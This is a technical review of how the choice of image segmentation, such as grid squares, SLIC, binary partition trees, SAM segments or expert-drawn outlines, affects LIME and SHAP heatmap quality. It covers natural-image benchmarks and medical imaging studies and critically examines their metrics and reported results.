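Some methods are designed in ways that make their heatmaps consistent across runs. SHAP's Partition Explainer draws no random masks, so repeated runs with the same budget match almost perfectly, whether that budget is 100 images or 5,000. The heatmaps can still differ between the two budgets. BayLIME combines the sampled evidence with a prior estimate of each segment's importance. If that estimate is the same in every run and has a large weight, the runs will agree even if the estimate is wrong.

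Repeated runs also don't show the effect of the segmentation, because they all use the same one. In the earlier example of a dog and a ball, cutting the dog's face into three pieces puts the ball first in LIME's limit scores, although the classifier relies more on the face. Some runs with few samples may put a piece of the face first by chance, but with enough samples every run ranks the ball first.

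## Controlled comparisons: changing the segmentation and keeping the rest fixed

A controlled comparison of segmentations changes only the segments and keeps the images, classifier, fill and budget the same. If the average quality of the explanations over many images then differs, the segments are the likely cause. Several recent studies come close to this design, but most also vary something else.

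### Grid squares and SLIC segments

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2025) treated explanation methods as pipelines with interchangeable parts: segmentation, mask sampling, mask smoothing and score calculation. They combined the options into more than 300 pipelines and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three convolutional networks. Every pipeline used about 49 segments, the number in a seven-by-seven grid. They measured explanation quality with Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG), on which a random ranking of pixels scores about zero.

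| Scoring method | SRG with a grid | SRG with SLIC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 2.9 |

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised the score by 16% for LIME and 20% for SHAP. Switching between LIME and SHAP changed the score by 0.4 at most. LIME scored slightly higher with the grid and SHAP with SLIC, so either method could have ranked first in a benchmark that used only one segmentation.

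Smoothing the masks raised the scores further. An ordinary mask hides a segment right up to its border, which adds a sharp edge that the classifier may respond to. A smooth mask fades from visible to hidden across the border. Pihlgren and Främling combined smooth masks with per-pixel scores in the style of RISE, a 2018 method that scores each pixel by averaging the classifier's outputs, with more weight on images in which that pixel was more visible. Two pixels in the same segment can then have different scores if one lies closer to an important neighbouring segment.

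Some of the gain from pixel scores may come from the way SRG works. When an image of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 49 segments, each contains about 1,000 pixels. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so the test hides them in an arbitrary order. Pixel scores break these ties, and even a rough guess at the order within a segment can score better than an arbitrary order.

The number of samples mattered more than the segmentation. With random masks, LIME's SRG was 6.8 at 50 samples, 24.1 at 400, and 25.8 at 4,000 to 8,000. These figures come from different settings from those in the table, so only the differences within each set are informative. Going from 50 to 400 samples raised SRG by 17.3, about seven times LIME's gain from SLIC.

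The score at 50 samples is low because the surrogate model has 50 unknowns (49 segment scores and an intercept). Without a ridge penalty, a regression with 50 coefficients can match 50 outputs exactly, which leaves no spare data to average out the noise. The earlier formula for sampling noise gives a signal close to zero here. At 400 samples there are eight outputs for each unknown, and LIME reaches 93% of its final score. Taking ten to twenty times as many samples raises the score by only 1.7, which is less than SLIC's advantage over the grid.

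The experiment used a fixed number of segments, so it does not show how many to use. It also does not show whether SLIC would keep its advantage with 200 segments, since small squares follow an outline better than large ones. The result for 400 samples does not apply to finer segmentations. At eight outputs per unknown, 200 segments would require about 1,600 samples, and more if the finer segmentation made the classifier's response less linear.

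### A partition tree that follows colour

SHAP's Partition Explainer also divides images without regard to their content, using rectangles. ShapBPT, by Rashid and colleagues, keeps the explainer's Owen calculation but replaces the rectangles with a *binary partition tree*, a structure originally developed for image and video encoding.

The algorithm builds this tree from the bottom up. Each pixel starts as its own region. At every step, the algorithm merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, until one region covers the whole image. The distance between two regions is

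(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter,

where all three quantities describe the region that the merger would create. The colour range is the difference between the highest and lowest value in a colour channel, and the formula adds up the squared ranges of the three channels. Reading the sequence of mergers backwards gives the cuts that the explainer will make.

In an invented example, merging two patches of sky would create a region of 2,000 pixels with a perimeter of 200 and a colour range of 10 in each of the three channels. The distance is 3 × 10² × 2,000 × √200, or about 8.5 million. Merging a patch of sky with a lion's ear would create a smaller region, with 1,100 pixels and a perimeter of 160, but its colour range would be 80 in each channel. The distance is then about 267 million, so the sky patches merge long before the ear joins the sky. The area term delays mergers between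 regions that are already large, which keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term delays mergers that would create ragged shapes.

Rashid and colleagues tested these terms on 100 photographs, using 100 evaluations per photograph. They measured *intersection over union* (IoU), or Jaccard overlap, between the highest-scoring pixels and a human-drawn outline of the object. The highest IoU at any cut-off fell by 3.8% without the perimeter term and by 24.4% without the colour term. Average IoU across all cut-offs fell by 2.7% and 12.6% respectively, so most of the formula's measured benefit comes from colour.

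The main comparison gave ShapBPT, the Partition Explainer and LIME the same budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. It also included methods that use a network's internals, such as *Grad-CAM*, which produces a blurred heatmap from one of the network's later layers. There were seven experiments:

| Model | Images | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 574 photographs | Labels the photograph |
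| Ideal linear model | 574 photographs | Returns the visible share of the object |
| SwinViT, a vision transformer | 621 photographs | Labels the photograph |
| ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | 593 photographs | Labels the photograph |
| Yolo11s | 274 everyday scenes | Detects objects |
| Convolutional network | 400 portraits | Recognises brown hair and eyeglasses |
| VAE-GAN | 280 pictures of hazelnuts | Detects defects |

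The comparison used four measures of heatmap quality: insertion, deletion and the two kinds of overlap with an outline. On average across the experiments, ShapBPT did better than the rectangles and the other methods, and it already surpassed most of them with 100 evaluations. With ResNet50, however, the rectangles scored slightly higher on insertion, though ShapBPT did better on deletion.

The paper shows these scores as box plots without a table of averages, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Its appendix gives p-values from an analysis of variance for every experiment and measure. The largest is 0.009, for overlap on the hazelnuts, and most of the others are far smaller. But these tests check whether all 9 to 14 methods in an experiment have the same average, so one very weak method can produce a tiny p-value even if ShapBPT and the rectangles perform equally well.

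Another problem with the LIME comparison is that the number of segments rose with the budget. LIME used one segment for every five evaluations, or 20, 100 and 200 segments. A larger budget therefore gave it finer segments but no more samples per segment, and Pihlgren and Främling's results suggest that more samples would have helped. The comparison doesn't show how LIME performs with 50 segments and 1,000 evaluations. For the hazelnuts, the appendix describes 100, 500 and 1,000 segments, as many as there were samples, although a figure in the same appendix shows LIME with 100 segments at a budget of 500. If the larger numbers are right, LIME had more unknowns than data in that experiment.

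### A model with a known answer

The ideal linear model avoids some of these difficulties. If G is the set of pixels inside the object's outline and S the set of visible pixels, it returns

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|.

The correct heatmap follows from the formula. Every pixel of the object contributes 1/|G| and every other pixel contributes nothing, whatever else is visible.

For a linear model, the Owen value equals the Shapley value under any tree. ShapBPT and the Partition Explainer would therefore produce identical heatmaps if they could split the image down to single pixels. Any difference between them comes from regions not yet split when the budget runs out. LIME's random masks also add no noise here, because a linear surrogate can match a linear model exactly once there are more samples than unknowns, apart from slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty. The experiment therefore isolates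 the effect of the regions better than the other six do.

ShapBPT beat the rectangles at all three budgets. Rashid and colleagues then repeated the comparison with budgets from 100 to 2,000 evaluations, in steps of 100, and found that the rectangles needed a much larger budget for similar scores. This fits the number of evaluations the Owen calculation needs. A hundred evaluations are only enough to split the image into eight rectangles and split some of those again, and an animal rarely fills a set of such rectangles. A tree that follows colour can separate the animal from the background in a few splits.

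But the known answer, G, is itself the outline of an object, so the experiment only shows that object-shaped regions save time when the model depends on exactly one object and on all of it equally. If G were a shadow across the floor or a square in the middle of the picture, the colour-based tree might have no advantage, and for the square, rectangles would probably do better.

### Segments from a foundation model

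Segmentation by colour still cuts a spotted dog into many pieces. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2025) use another neural network to segment the image. Their method, DSEG-LIME, mainly uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a *foundation model*, which is a large network that can be reused for many tasks without further training. SAM has learned to outline objects and their parts from a very large collection of images. LIME uses only these outlines, and the classifier being explained remains a separate network.

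DSEG-LIME uses SAM to find the region around each point of a 32 by 32 grid. It discards regions of fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a hierarchy. A smaller region becomes the child of a larger one if the share of its area inside the larger region exceeds a threshold. For example, the top level might contain an aeroplane, with its body and wings below it. DSEG-LIME assigns any pixels that no region covers to the nearest region.

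LIME then scores the top-level regions as usual. If the user requests a second level, DSEG-LIME replaces the highest-scoring regions with their children and runs LIME again.

The main test compared SAM's top-level segments with those of SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method and watershed. It used 97 real and three AI-generated images, the EfficientNetB4 classifier, mean-colour fill and 256 altered images per explanation. SAM produced an average of about 21 segments per image, and Knab and colleagues tuned the other algorithms to produce similar numbers. Each explanation consisted of up to three segments that scored well above average.

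The table gives the results for standard LIME. If an explanation is good, the classifier should keep its label when everything else in the image is hidden, and change it when the explanation is hidden.

| Segmentation | Same label with only the explanation visible (of 100) | Label changes with the explanation hidden (of 100) | Share of image highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 77 | 72 | 17% |
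| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 15% |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 12% |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 12% |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 12% |

SAM has a large lead when the explanation is hidden, but almost none when only the explanation is visible, where watershed did best. The theory of LIME scores suggests why. A classifier can often recognise an animal from any of several parts. If SLIC cuts the animal into six pieces, showing the three in the explanation may be enough for the right label, but hiding them leaves the other three visible. SAM puts the whole animal into one segment, so hiding the explanation removes all of it.

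At the second level, where DSEG-LIME split the most important objects into parts, hiding the explanation changed only 45 labels instead of 72, close to SLIC's 39. The highlighted area barely shrank, from 17% to 16% of the image. With only the explanation visible, 63 images kept their label, fewer than with SLIC. This supports the interpretation that SAM's advantage in the main test comes more from keeping objects whole than from the accuracy of its outlines.

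Hiding more of a picture is more likely to change its label, so SAM's larger highlighted area explains part of the difference in the table, but not all of it. In a smaller test on 50 images, the explanations highlighted 16% of the image with the newer SAM 2 and 15% with SLIC. Hiding the highlighted area changed 34 labels with SAM 2 and 21 with SLIC.

How much SAM helps also depends on the classifier:

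| Classifier | Labels changed with SAM | Labels changed with SLIC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 33 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 8 |
| ConvNext | 67 | 64 | 3 |

A difference of three images out of 100 could easily be due to chance. SAM also highlighted 4 to 5 percentage points more of the image than SLIC for the last three classifiers. A user who read only the EfficientNetB4 result would expect far too much from SAM on ConvNext.

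Knab and colleagues also ran every segmentation with three LIME variants, BayLIME, GLIME and S-LIME (which they call SLIME). For EfficientNetB4, switching variants while keeping the segmentation changed the counts in the first table by at most four images. This agrees with Pihlgren and Främling, who found that how the scores are calculated mattered least. The one exception was in a test that hides segments one after another, where lower scores are better. SAM segments scored 1.12 with standard LIME, worse than SLIC's 0.81, but between 0.44 and 0.50 with the three variants. The same gap between standard LIME and its variants appeared for all four classifiers, so it is unlikely to be noise.

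Larger differences in the scoring method can have larger effects. Explain Any Concept, an earlier method, also uses SAM segments but uses the network's internals to help calculate Shapley values. On 50 images with a ResNet, 35 kept their label when only the Explain Any Concept explanation was visible, compared with 20 for DSEG-LIME. Hiding the explanation changed 38 labels, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME. But Explain Any Concept took 327 seconds per explanation, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME, and it does not work with every type of classifier.

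Better segments did not make scores much more consistent across repeated runs. Over 16 runs with EfficientNetB4, the average standard deviation of a segment's score was 0.010 with SAM and between 0.011 and 0.012 with the other four algorithms. With ResNet-101, SAM had the highest average standard deviation of the five.

### When the segmentation model fails

DSEG-LIME depends on SAM to divide the image into useful segments. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM failed to separate the camouflaged crab from its background and returned the whole image as a single segment, which left LIME with nothing to compare. With SLIC, which spreads its segments over the picture, LIME still produced an explanation. Knab and colleagues expect similar problems in fields where finding the relevant features takes expert knowledge.

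In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the 500-pixel minimum merges any region smaller than about 1% of the picture into a neighbour. If a classifier relied on a small label in the corner, the heatmap could mark the entire merged region as important.

Large segments can also hide which part of an object matters. One test image showed a cross between a horse and a zebra, which EfficientNetB4 labelled "zebra" with a probability of 17%. The top-level explanation highlighted the whole animal, which would have fitted "horse" just as well. Only the second level highlighted the striped parts. The top level was therefore less informative about this prediction, although it did best when Knab and colleagues hid the regions that the explanations highlighted.

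### Grouping regions by the classifier's response

O-Shap, by Zhou and colleagues, groups regions by the classifier's own outputs rather than by colour or SAM's outlines. An edge detector first divides the image into small closed regions. O-Shap then runs the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the image filled with a mean value. It merges neighbouring regions with similar outputs first and continues level by level until the whole image is one region. The resulting tree provides the groups for the Owen value.

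Zhou and colleagues argue that a tree should satisfy a condition they call the positive T-property. If the classifier assigns a region to a category, it must assign every larger region containing that region to the same category. For example, if it recognises a dog from the face alone, it should still recognise one when the region grows to include the body. Rectangles can break this condition by adding distracting background to the face. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that O-Shap's trees always satisfy the condition.

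The proof assumes that the output for a merged region is the average of the outputs for its parts, but real classifiers need not behave this way. In the earlier example of a lion, the animal alone gave 0.60 and the background alone 0.20, which average 0.40, but both together gave 0.90. The proof also requires merged regions to have similar outputs, yet the algorithm must eventually join very different ones because it ends with the whole image. If revealing more of an image never lowers the classifier's output, every tree satisfies the condition, including one made of rectangles. So the condition does little to identify a good tree.

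The merging rule can also miss a connection between regions that matter only together. A detector that responds only when two regions are both present returns zero for each alone, just as it does for an irrelevant patch of sky. O-Shap's rule then gives no basis for merging the two regions with each other rather than with the sky. The measure Q that Zheng and colleagues proposed for judging groups would detect the connection, but it requires the output for every possible mask.

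O-Shap's main test used a ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50, which ShapBPT's experiments also used and which contains photographs with outlined objects. O-Shap's heatmaps had an average overlap of 0.338 with the outlined objects, compared with 0.278 for standard SHAP and 0.225 for h-SHAP, another hierarchical method. The share of the heatmap's score that fell on the outlined objects was almost the same for O-Shap and SHAP, at 0.569 and 0.566. On a measure based on boxes drawn around the objects, O-Shap scored 0.471 and SHAP 0.615.

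None of these numbers isolates the effect of the tree. Zhou and colleagues compared O-Shap with versions that use rectangles or SLIC segments, but they present only example heatmaps. They also list a measure that tracks the classifier's output as pixels change, but their results table omits it.

### Do object-shaped segments only look right?

With all three methods, a heatmap that traces an object looks convincing whether or not the classifier uses the object. Scoring heatmaps by their overlap with an object's outline has the same weakness, because it gives higher scores to methods that draw object-shaped regions.

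Studies of human preferences cannot settle the matter. Rashid and colleagues showed 20 graduate students four heatmaps for each of four photographs and asked them to rank the heatmaps by how much they helped in understanding the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the Partition Explainer's rectangles in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles is statistically significant (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The students later said they preferred ShapBPT because its maps looked crisp and had little noise, neither of which shows that a map is accurate.

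Knab and colleagues asked 87 people to rank explanations of 20 images by how well they explained the concept that the classifier had predicted, from 1 for the least effective to 5 for the most. SAM segments averaged 4.16 and came first in 60% of the rankings. Felzenszwalb's method averaged 3.25, SLIC 3.01, watershed 2.59 and quickshift 1.99. For the label "airplane", a neat cut-out of an aeroplane is an obvious choice even to someone who knows nothing about the classifier. The rankings also differ from the results of the tests on the classifier. People clearly preferred SLIC to watershed, but watershed did slightly better in the tests, both when the explanation was hidden and when it was the only thing visible.

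Rashid and colleagues reply that overlap scores do not bias the comparison because every method faces the same conditions. This does not answer the objection, because a test can apply the same rule to every method and still favour those that draw object-shaped regions. Their ideal linear model is a better reply, but it covers only the case in which the object is the evidence. They concede that for real networks the object's outline at best approximates what the network has learned.

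This matters most for the SwinViT results. ShapBPT's heatmaps concentrated on the object while the other methods spread importance over the background, and the paper counts this in ShapBPT's favour. Vision transformers cope well with partly hidden objects, so hiding a single region may change the output very little. The diffuse heatmaps could therefore be noisy, but they could also accurately reflect what the network uses. ShapBPT's better insertion and deletion scores on the same network are stronger evidence for the method than its more concentrated heatmaps.

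Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, so they added tests on the classifier's outputs. They also explained a version of the classifier with randomised weights. If SAM's outlines alone determined the result, the explanation would stay the same and still lead to the original label. With SAM, the explanation led to a different prediction in 74 of 100 cases, compared with 67 to 70 for the other segmentations. So LIME does not automatically select the main object whenever SAM outlines it as a segment, but the check does not show that LIME selects the right segment for the real classifier.

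Segment shape can bias tests that hide or reveal regions. When only the object's segment is visible, its outline shows the classifier the object's exact silhouette, which may itself be a clue. The silhouette also remains when a flat colour covers the object, and may keep the output high. Object-shaped segments could therefore score better in tests that reveal regions and worse in tests that hide them. None of the studies measures the size of these effects.

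### Where the results can be compared

The evidence that segments should follow the image's content is strongest in experiments that changed little else. SLIC outperformed the grid under both LIME and SHAP on a measure that uses only the classifier's outputs. ShapBPT's tree outperformed the rectangles when both used the same Owen calculation and budgets. Both results are averages over hundreds of images, so they don't guarantee a better heatmap for any particular photograph.

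The content-based methods are much harder to rank against each other because studies measure different things. Pihlgren and Främling hide pixels in order of their scores and average the outputs. Knab and colleagues hide at most three segments and count changed labels, which favours segmentations that keep an object whole. Zhou and colleagues mostly measure agreement with human outlines. A segmentation could do better than others on one of these measures and worse on another, as watershed and SLIC did.

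Results from different papers are not directly comparable, even when they use the same images. Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on a publicly available ResNet50, while Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap on a ResNet50 they had trained further, although both used ImageNet-S50. The numbers of segments also differ: about 49 in Pihlgren and Främling's pipelines, about 21 in the tests of DSEG-LIME, and 20 to 200 for LIME in the ShapBPT experiments. Quickshift's poor results with about 21 segments, for instance, may not apply to LIME's default settings, which usually produce several times as many.

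## Medical and biological images: comparing explanations with regions marked by people

In medical imaging, specialists often mark the part of a picture that shows the disease, such as a parasite in a blood cell or a shadow on an X-ray. Several studies judge segmentations for LIME by how closely the segments that LIME highlights match the marked region.

### Malaria parasites in blood cells

In an early comparison of this kind, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet50 to recognise blood cells infected with malaria. It labelled 96.4% of the test images correctly. They selected 100 test images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection. The network recognised 85 of them, and for these the researchers measured the Jaccard overlap between LIME's highest-scoring segment and a region marked by hand.

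| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC, tuned | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed, tuned | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Tuning mattered more than the choice of algorithm. It raised quickshift's score by 0.37, while the four tuned algorithms differed by at most 0.12. Tuned SLIC scored 0.44 higher than default quickshift, but most of that gap disappears when quickshift is tuned too.

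However, Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm to maximise this score, and they do not say which images they used for tuning. If they used the 85 test images, the table shows how closely each algorithm can match these markings, and scores might be lower on new cells.

The highest scores are also suspicious. A round mark covering 1,000 pixels has an outline about 112 pixels long. To reach an overlap of 0.98, a segment would have to follow that outline to within about a fifth of a pixel on average, which is more precise than anyone draws by hand.

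One possible explanation is that pixels outside both regions counted as agreement. Schallner and colleagues give no formula and do not say whether they counted these pixels. In 2019, scikit-learn, a standard Python library, still had a function called jaccard_similarity_score that returned the share of matching values when given two flat lists of zeros and ones. Suppose a parasite covers 2% of the image and LIME picks a segment covering 1% somewhere else. The true Jaccard overlap is 0, but 97% of the pixels match. Such a measure gives higher scores to small segments wherever they are, and Schallner and colleagues describe the compact watershed segments as very small and evenly sized.

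They do not expect their ranking to hold for every kind of image. They suggest that Felzenszwalb's method might do best where the relevant features are large and irregular.

### Chest X-rays

Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Evaluating the quality of visual explanations on chest X-ray images*. They trained InceptionV3 to recognise conditions such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They then used LIME on 2,000 X-rays from another collection, in which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Each explanation used 3,000 altered images.

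Their score is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, for which lower values are better. It treats each region as a total of 1 spread evenly over the region's pixels. If E is the distribution for the explanation, G the one for the radiologists' boxes and M the average of the two, the score is

½ Σ E log(E/M) + ½ Σ G log(G/M),

summed over all pixels. For the network's most probable label, the averages were:

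| Segmentation | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.576 | 0.558 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.565 | 0.559 |
| Quickshift | 0.619 | 0.607 |

Here the choice of algorithm mattered more than tuning, the reverse of the malaria result. With default settings, switching from quickshift to Felzenszwalb's method improved the score by 0.054, while tuning improved no algorithm's score by more than 0.018. Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar searched for promising settings on only 50 X-rays, then chose among them based on the general demands of medical imaging. Their tuned quickshift also kept LIME's default kernel_size.

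All six average scores are poor. The paper gives the score a maximum of 1, but most of its worked examples match the formula only with natural logarithms, which make the maximum 0.693. In those examples, scores between 0.56 and 0.58 correspond to Jaccard overlaps of 0.07 to 0.10. So even with the best segmentation, LIME's highlighted segments typically missed most of the boxed area or covered far more than the boxes. Either LIME failed to find what the network was using, or the network was using something outside the boxes, and the score doesn't show which.

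This score is the same for all complete misses, because the logarithm is log 2 at every pixel that belongs to only one of the regions, wherever the pixel is. It therefore cannot make a near miss count for more than a distant one, although Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar chose it partly for that purpose. Their paper nevertheless lists 0.693, 0.734 and 0.806 for three complete misses, and the last two exceed the score's maximum with natural logarithms.

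In the same three examples, counting the background makes agreement look misleadingly high. Between 97.7% and 98.7% of the pixels match, even though the Jaccard overlap is 0 in each.

### Removing the random masks

*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) replaces LIME's random masks with a fixed search, because a heatmap that changed with every run would be of little use to radiologists. The algorithm first hides each segment on its own, using mean-colour fill, and keeps the mask only if the network's probability for the label stays above a threshold. It then extends the masks it has kept by hiding neighbouring segments, applying the same threshold. This is meant to avoid altered images so unlike real X-rays that the network's output becomes unreliable.

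MindfulLIME and LIME were both run ten times on each of 200 X-rays with three segmentation algorithms, and LIME used 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 altered images. MindfulLIME was 100% stable with every segmentation algorithm. LIME became more stable with more altered images but never reached 100%.

MindfulLIME's 100% stability follows from its design because, like SHAP's Partition Explainer, it draws no random masks. The paper defines stability as the average Jaccard overlap between the explanation and the radiologists' boxes over ten runs. By that definition, 100% would mean that every explanation matched the boxes exactly, so the figure makes sense only as a measure of agreement between runs.

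The location results are more informative. MindfulLIME's highlighted segments were closer to the radiologists' boxes than LIME's with all three segmentation algorithms, whether the explanation showed one segment or four. The shallowest search, with two levels, was best in every setting except quickshift with one segment. The paper shows these scores only in charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

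The cost depends heavily on the number of segments:

| Segmentation | Average segments | LIME, 1,000 images | MindfulLIME, two levels | MindfulLIME, four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 49 | 12 s | 173 images, 15 s | 1,183 images, 92 s |
| Quickshift | 66 | 12 s | 261 images, 22 s | 3,275 images, 258 s |
| Felzenszwalb | 158 | 14 s | 834 images, 69 s | 17,836 images, 1,763 s |

The filter has a serious drawback: it could remove the most important segment from the explanation. Suppose the network gives "collapsed lung" a probability of 0.90, and hiding one segment lowers it to 0.60. The threshold for this label is 0.79, so the algorithm discards the mask and, according to the published steps, never hides that segment again. The regression then has no image in which the segment is missing, and the ridge penalty sets its score to zero.

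This should happen less often for labels with low thresholds, which go down to 0.16. When most masks pass, the two-level search hides only one or two neighbouring segments at a time, so it resembles the leave-one-out test. The search may agree better with the boxes because it stays close to the original image rather than because it removes randomness.

### Tumours in lymph-node tissue

Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, compared segmentation methods on small microscope images of lymph nodes, some containing tumour tissue. They used SLIC, quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method to produce LIME explanations for two networks, adjusting the settings so that all three methods gave the same number of segments for each image. With 10,000 altered images per explanation, scores typically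 changed by no more than 0.001 between runs, while the largest scores were between 0.5 and 0.9. Differences between the heatmaps therefore came almost entirely from the shapes of the segments.

The segmentations differed most on images that tumour tissue filled almost evenly. With SLIC and quickshift, every segment scored close to zero. Felzenszwalb's method sometimes merged most of the tissue into one segment, which often scored above 0.95. This fits the theory of LIME scores if any piece of tumour is enough for the network to predict a tumour, because splitting the tissue shrinks every piece's score. The heatmap was also almost blank for a grid of 576 squares. The theory predicts this even if the tissue as a whole is decisive, though Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues thought such small squares contained too little visual information.

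They judged agreement with pathologists' markings by eye, without an overlap score. In the examples they show, when the marking covered only part of an image, the highest scores fell inside it. The highlighted areas were often smaller than the marked ones, which they took as a sign that the networks needed less visual information than a pathologist does.

Another possible explanation is the way the training images were labelled. An image counted as positive only if its central square, one ninth of the area, contained tumour tissue, while the pathologists marked tumour wherever it appeared. A network that had learned the labelling rule perfectly would ignore tumour outside the central square, so a faithful heatmap would leave much of the marked region blank.

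The same team later automated the choice of settings with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a varied set of candidates, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva, 2020, *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*). Each candidate was a choice of Felzenszwalb's scale, sigma and min_size. The algorithm searched for explanations with a high R², a high top score and the smallest possible top segment. The final heatmap averages those of all the candidates that no other candidate clearly beats, 37 of them on average.

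In one example, the top segment covered at least 30% of the image in most of the early high-scoring candidates. The search also found much smaller segments that still scored highly. The averaged heatmaps show graded regions instead of one large block.

In seven of the eight images tested, the highest-scoring area lay inside the pathologists' marking. This is better evidence than the malaria scores in one respect, because the algorithm did not use the markings. But the paper does not give the size of the marked areas. If each covered half of its image, random locations would fall inside the marking in at least seven of the eight images 3.5% of the time, rising to 26% if each covered 70%.

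The search goals also favour explanations with one small, decisive region, even if the network uses evidence spread across the image. With only 200 altered images per candidate, a fine segmentation could reach a high R² by fitting noise. But four runs with different random masks agreed well on the high-scoring areas, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Each run took six to eight hours for a single image.

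### When a faithful explanation should disagree

Judging an explanation by an expert's markings assumes that the network relies on what the expert marked. In their X-ray study, Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar explicitly assume that when the network gets the label right, a good explanation should overlap with the radiologists' boxes as much as possible. But a network can get the label right by relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

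For example, a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs might respond to the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the tube instead of the area inside the radiologist's box. A developer who chose the segmentation whose heatmaps best matched the boxes might reject this heatmap in favour of one that highlights the lung, and so overlook a dangerous fault in the network.

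Schallner and colleagues also trained a network to recognise stress in tobacco plants. It labelled only 50% of the test images correctly, no better than guessing between the two labels, so they stopped that part of the study. If LIME had outlined the stressed leaves for this network, that would have been a reason to doubt the explanation.

Medical papers nevertheless treat agreement as evidence about the network. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* used LIME with about 50 SLIC segments and found that the highlighted regions mostly lay on the lesion. It concludes that the network "focuses on the right features for diagnosis". But a lesion is usually the most distinct object in the picture, so a segmentation based on colour tends to outline it whatever the network uses. Even if the network uses the lesion, the overlap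 does not show whether it relies on a medically meaningful feature or on something incidental, such as the lighting.

*A triple pronged approach for ulcerative colitis severity classification* compares the regions SHAP highlights with boxes drawn by experts on 31 images of the bowel, and takes the overlap as a sign that the predictions are trustworthy. It reports an average Jaccard overlap of 0.73 and *Dice coefficient* of 0.68. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and is never lower than the Jaccard overlap. A Jaccard overlap of 0.73 corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.84, so either at least one of the figures is wrong or they describe different regions.

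Agreement between an explanation and the region people marked is more informative when separate evidence shows what the network uses. If hiding the marked region sharply lowers the network's output, and hiding other regions of the same size does not, an explanation that misses the marked region is probably wrong. A study of scanned documents goes further by using a misleading cue that the researchers know about in advance.

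### Segments drawn by the user

Experts can also mark regions before the explanation is generated and use them as segments. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a tool for this. The user draws or uploads an outline, and the tool divides the areas inside and outside it separately, so no segment crosses the outline. The user can choose how many segments each area gets.

In the skin-lesion examples, LIME's default segmentation divided one sharply outlined lesion into only two segments, too few for the heatmap to show which part of the lesion mattered. In a lesion of several colours, some default segments contained both damaged and healthy skin. A drawn outline kept the two apart, and the user could also divide the lesion into smaller segments.

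Hryniewska and colleagues also tested the effect of noise on ten images of handwritten digits, using the same segmentation algorithm with and without a hand-drawn outline of the digit. When the noise was strong, the heatmaps changed less with the outline, partly because the outline stays fixed while automatic segments shift with the noise. In a separate study, 20 people tried both methods on five non-medical photographs and rated LIMEcraft higher on every question. Like the ShapBPT user study, this measures preference rather than accuracy.

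Segments drawn by an expert can bias the explanation toward what the expert expects. LIME can still score a drawn lesion near zero if the network ignores it, but a lesion drawn as one large segment has the usual advantage of large segments in LIME's ranking. The lesion's score also includes the effect of any hair or ruler that crosses it. Anything the expert overlooks may end up in a segment with unrelated background. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that people will not mark a lesion they have not noticed.

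Choosing among automatic segmentations carries a similar risk. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues present a tool for comparing LIME explanations of brain scans under different settings. They describe a user who at first skips explanations based on large segments because these also highlight healthy tissue. They hope doctors will eventually be able to choose settings that give a faithful explanation "aligned with their mental model". But a faithful explanation will not match a doctor's mental model if the network relies on something the doctor does not expect.

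The best argument for drawn segments is that they let experts test a specific hypothesis that could prove false. Hryniewska and colleagues suggest uploading known outlines of lung lesions to check whether the lesions matter to a network's prediction. The test is most convincing if the expert draws the region before seeing any heatmap and compares its score with those of other regions of the same size. A high score would support the claim that the network uses the lesion, but would not show that it uses only the lesion.

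LIMEcraft also lets users test other hypotheses by editing the image. One network classified a photograph of a harmless mole as a mole with a probability of 55%. After Hryniewska and colleagues changed the lesion's colour, the network classified it as a benign keratosis, another harmless growth, with a probability of 99.8%. Removing hair from the original photograph lowered the probability of a mole to 34% and made melanoma, a skin cancer, the most probable label. The researchers describe the effect of the hair as modest, even though it changed the predicted label. Either the network was using the hair, or it was reacting to the artificial skin that the tool painted in its place.

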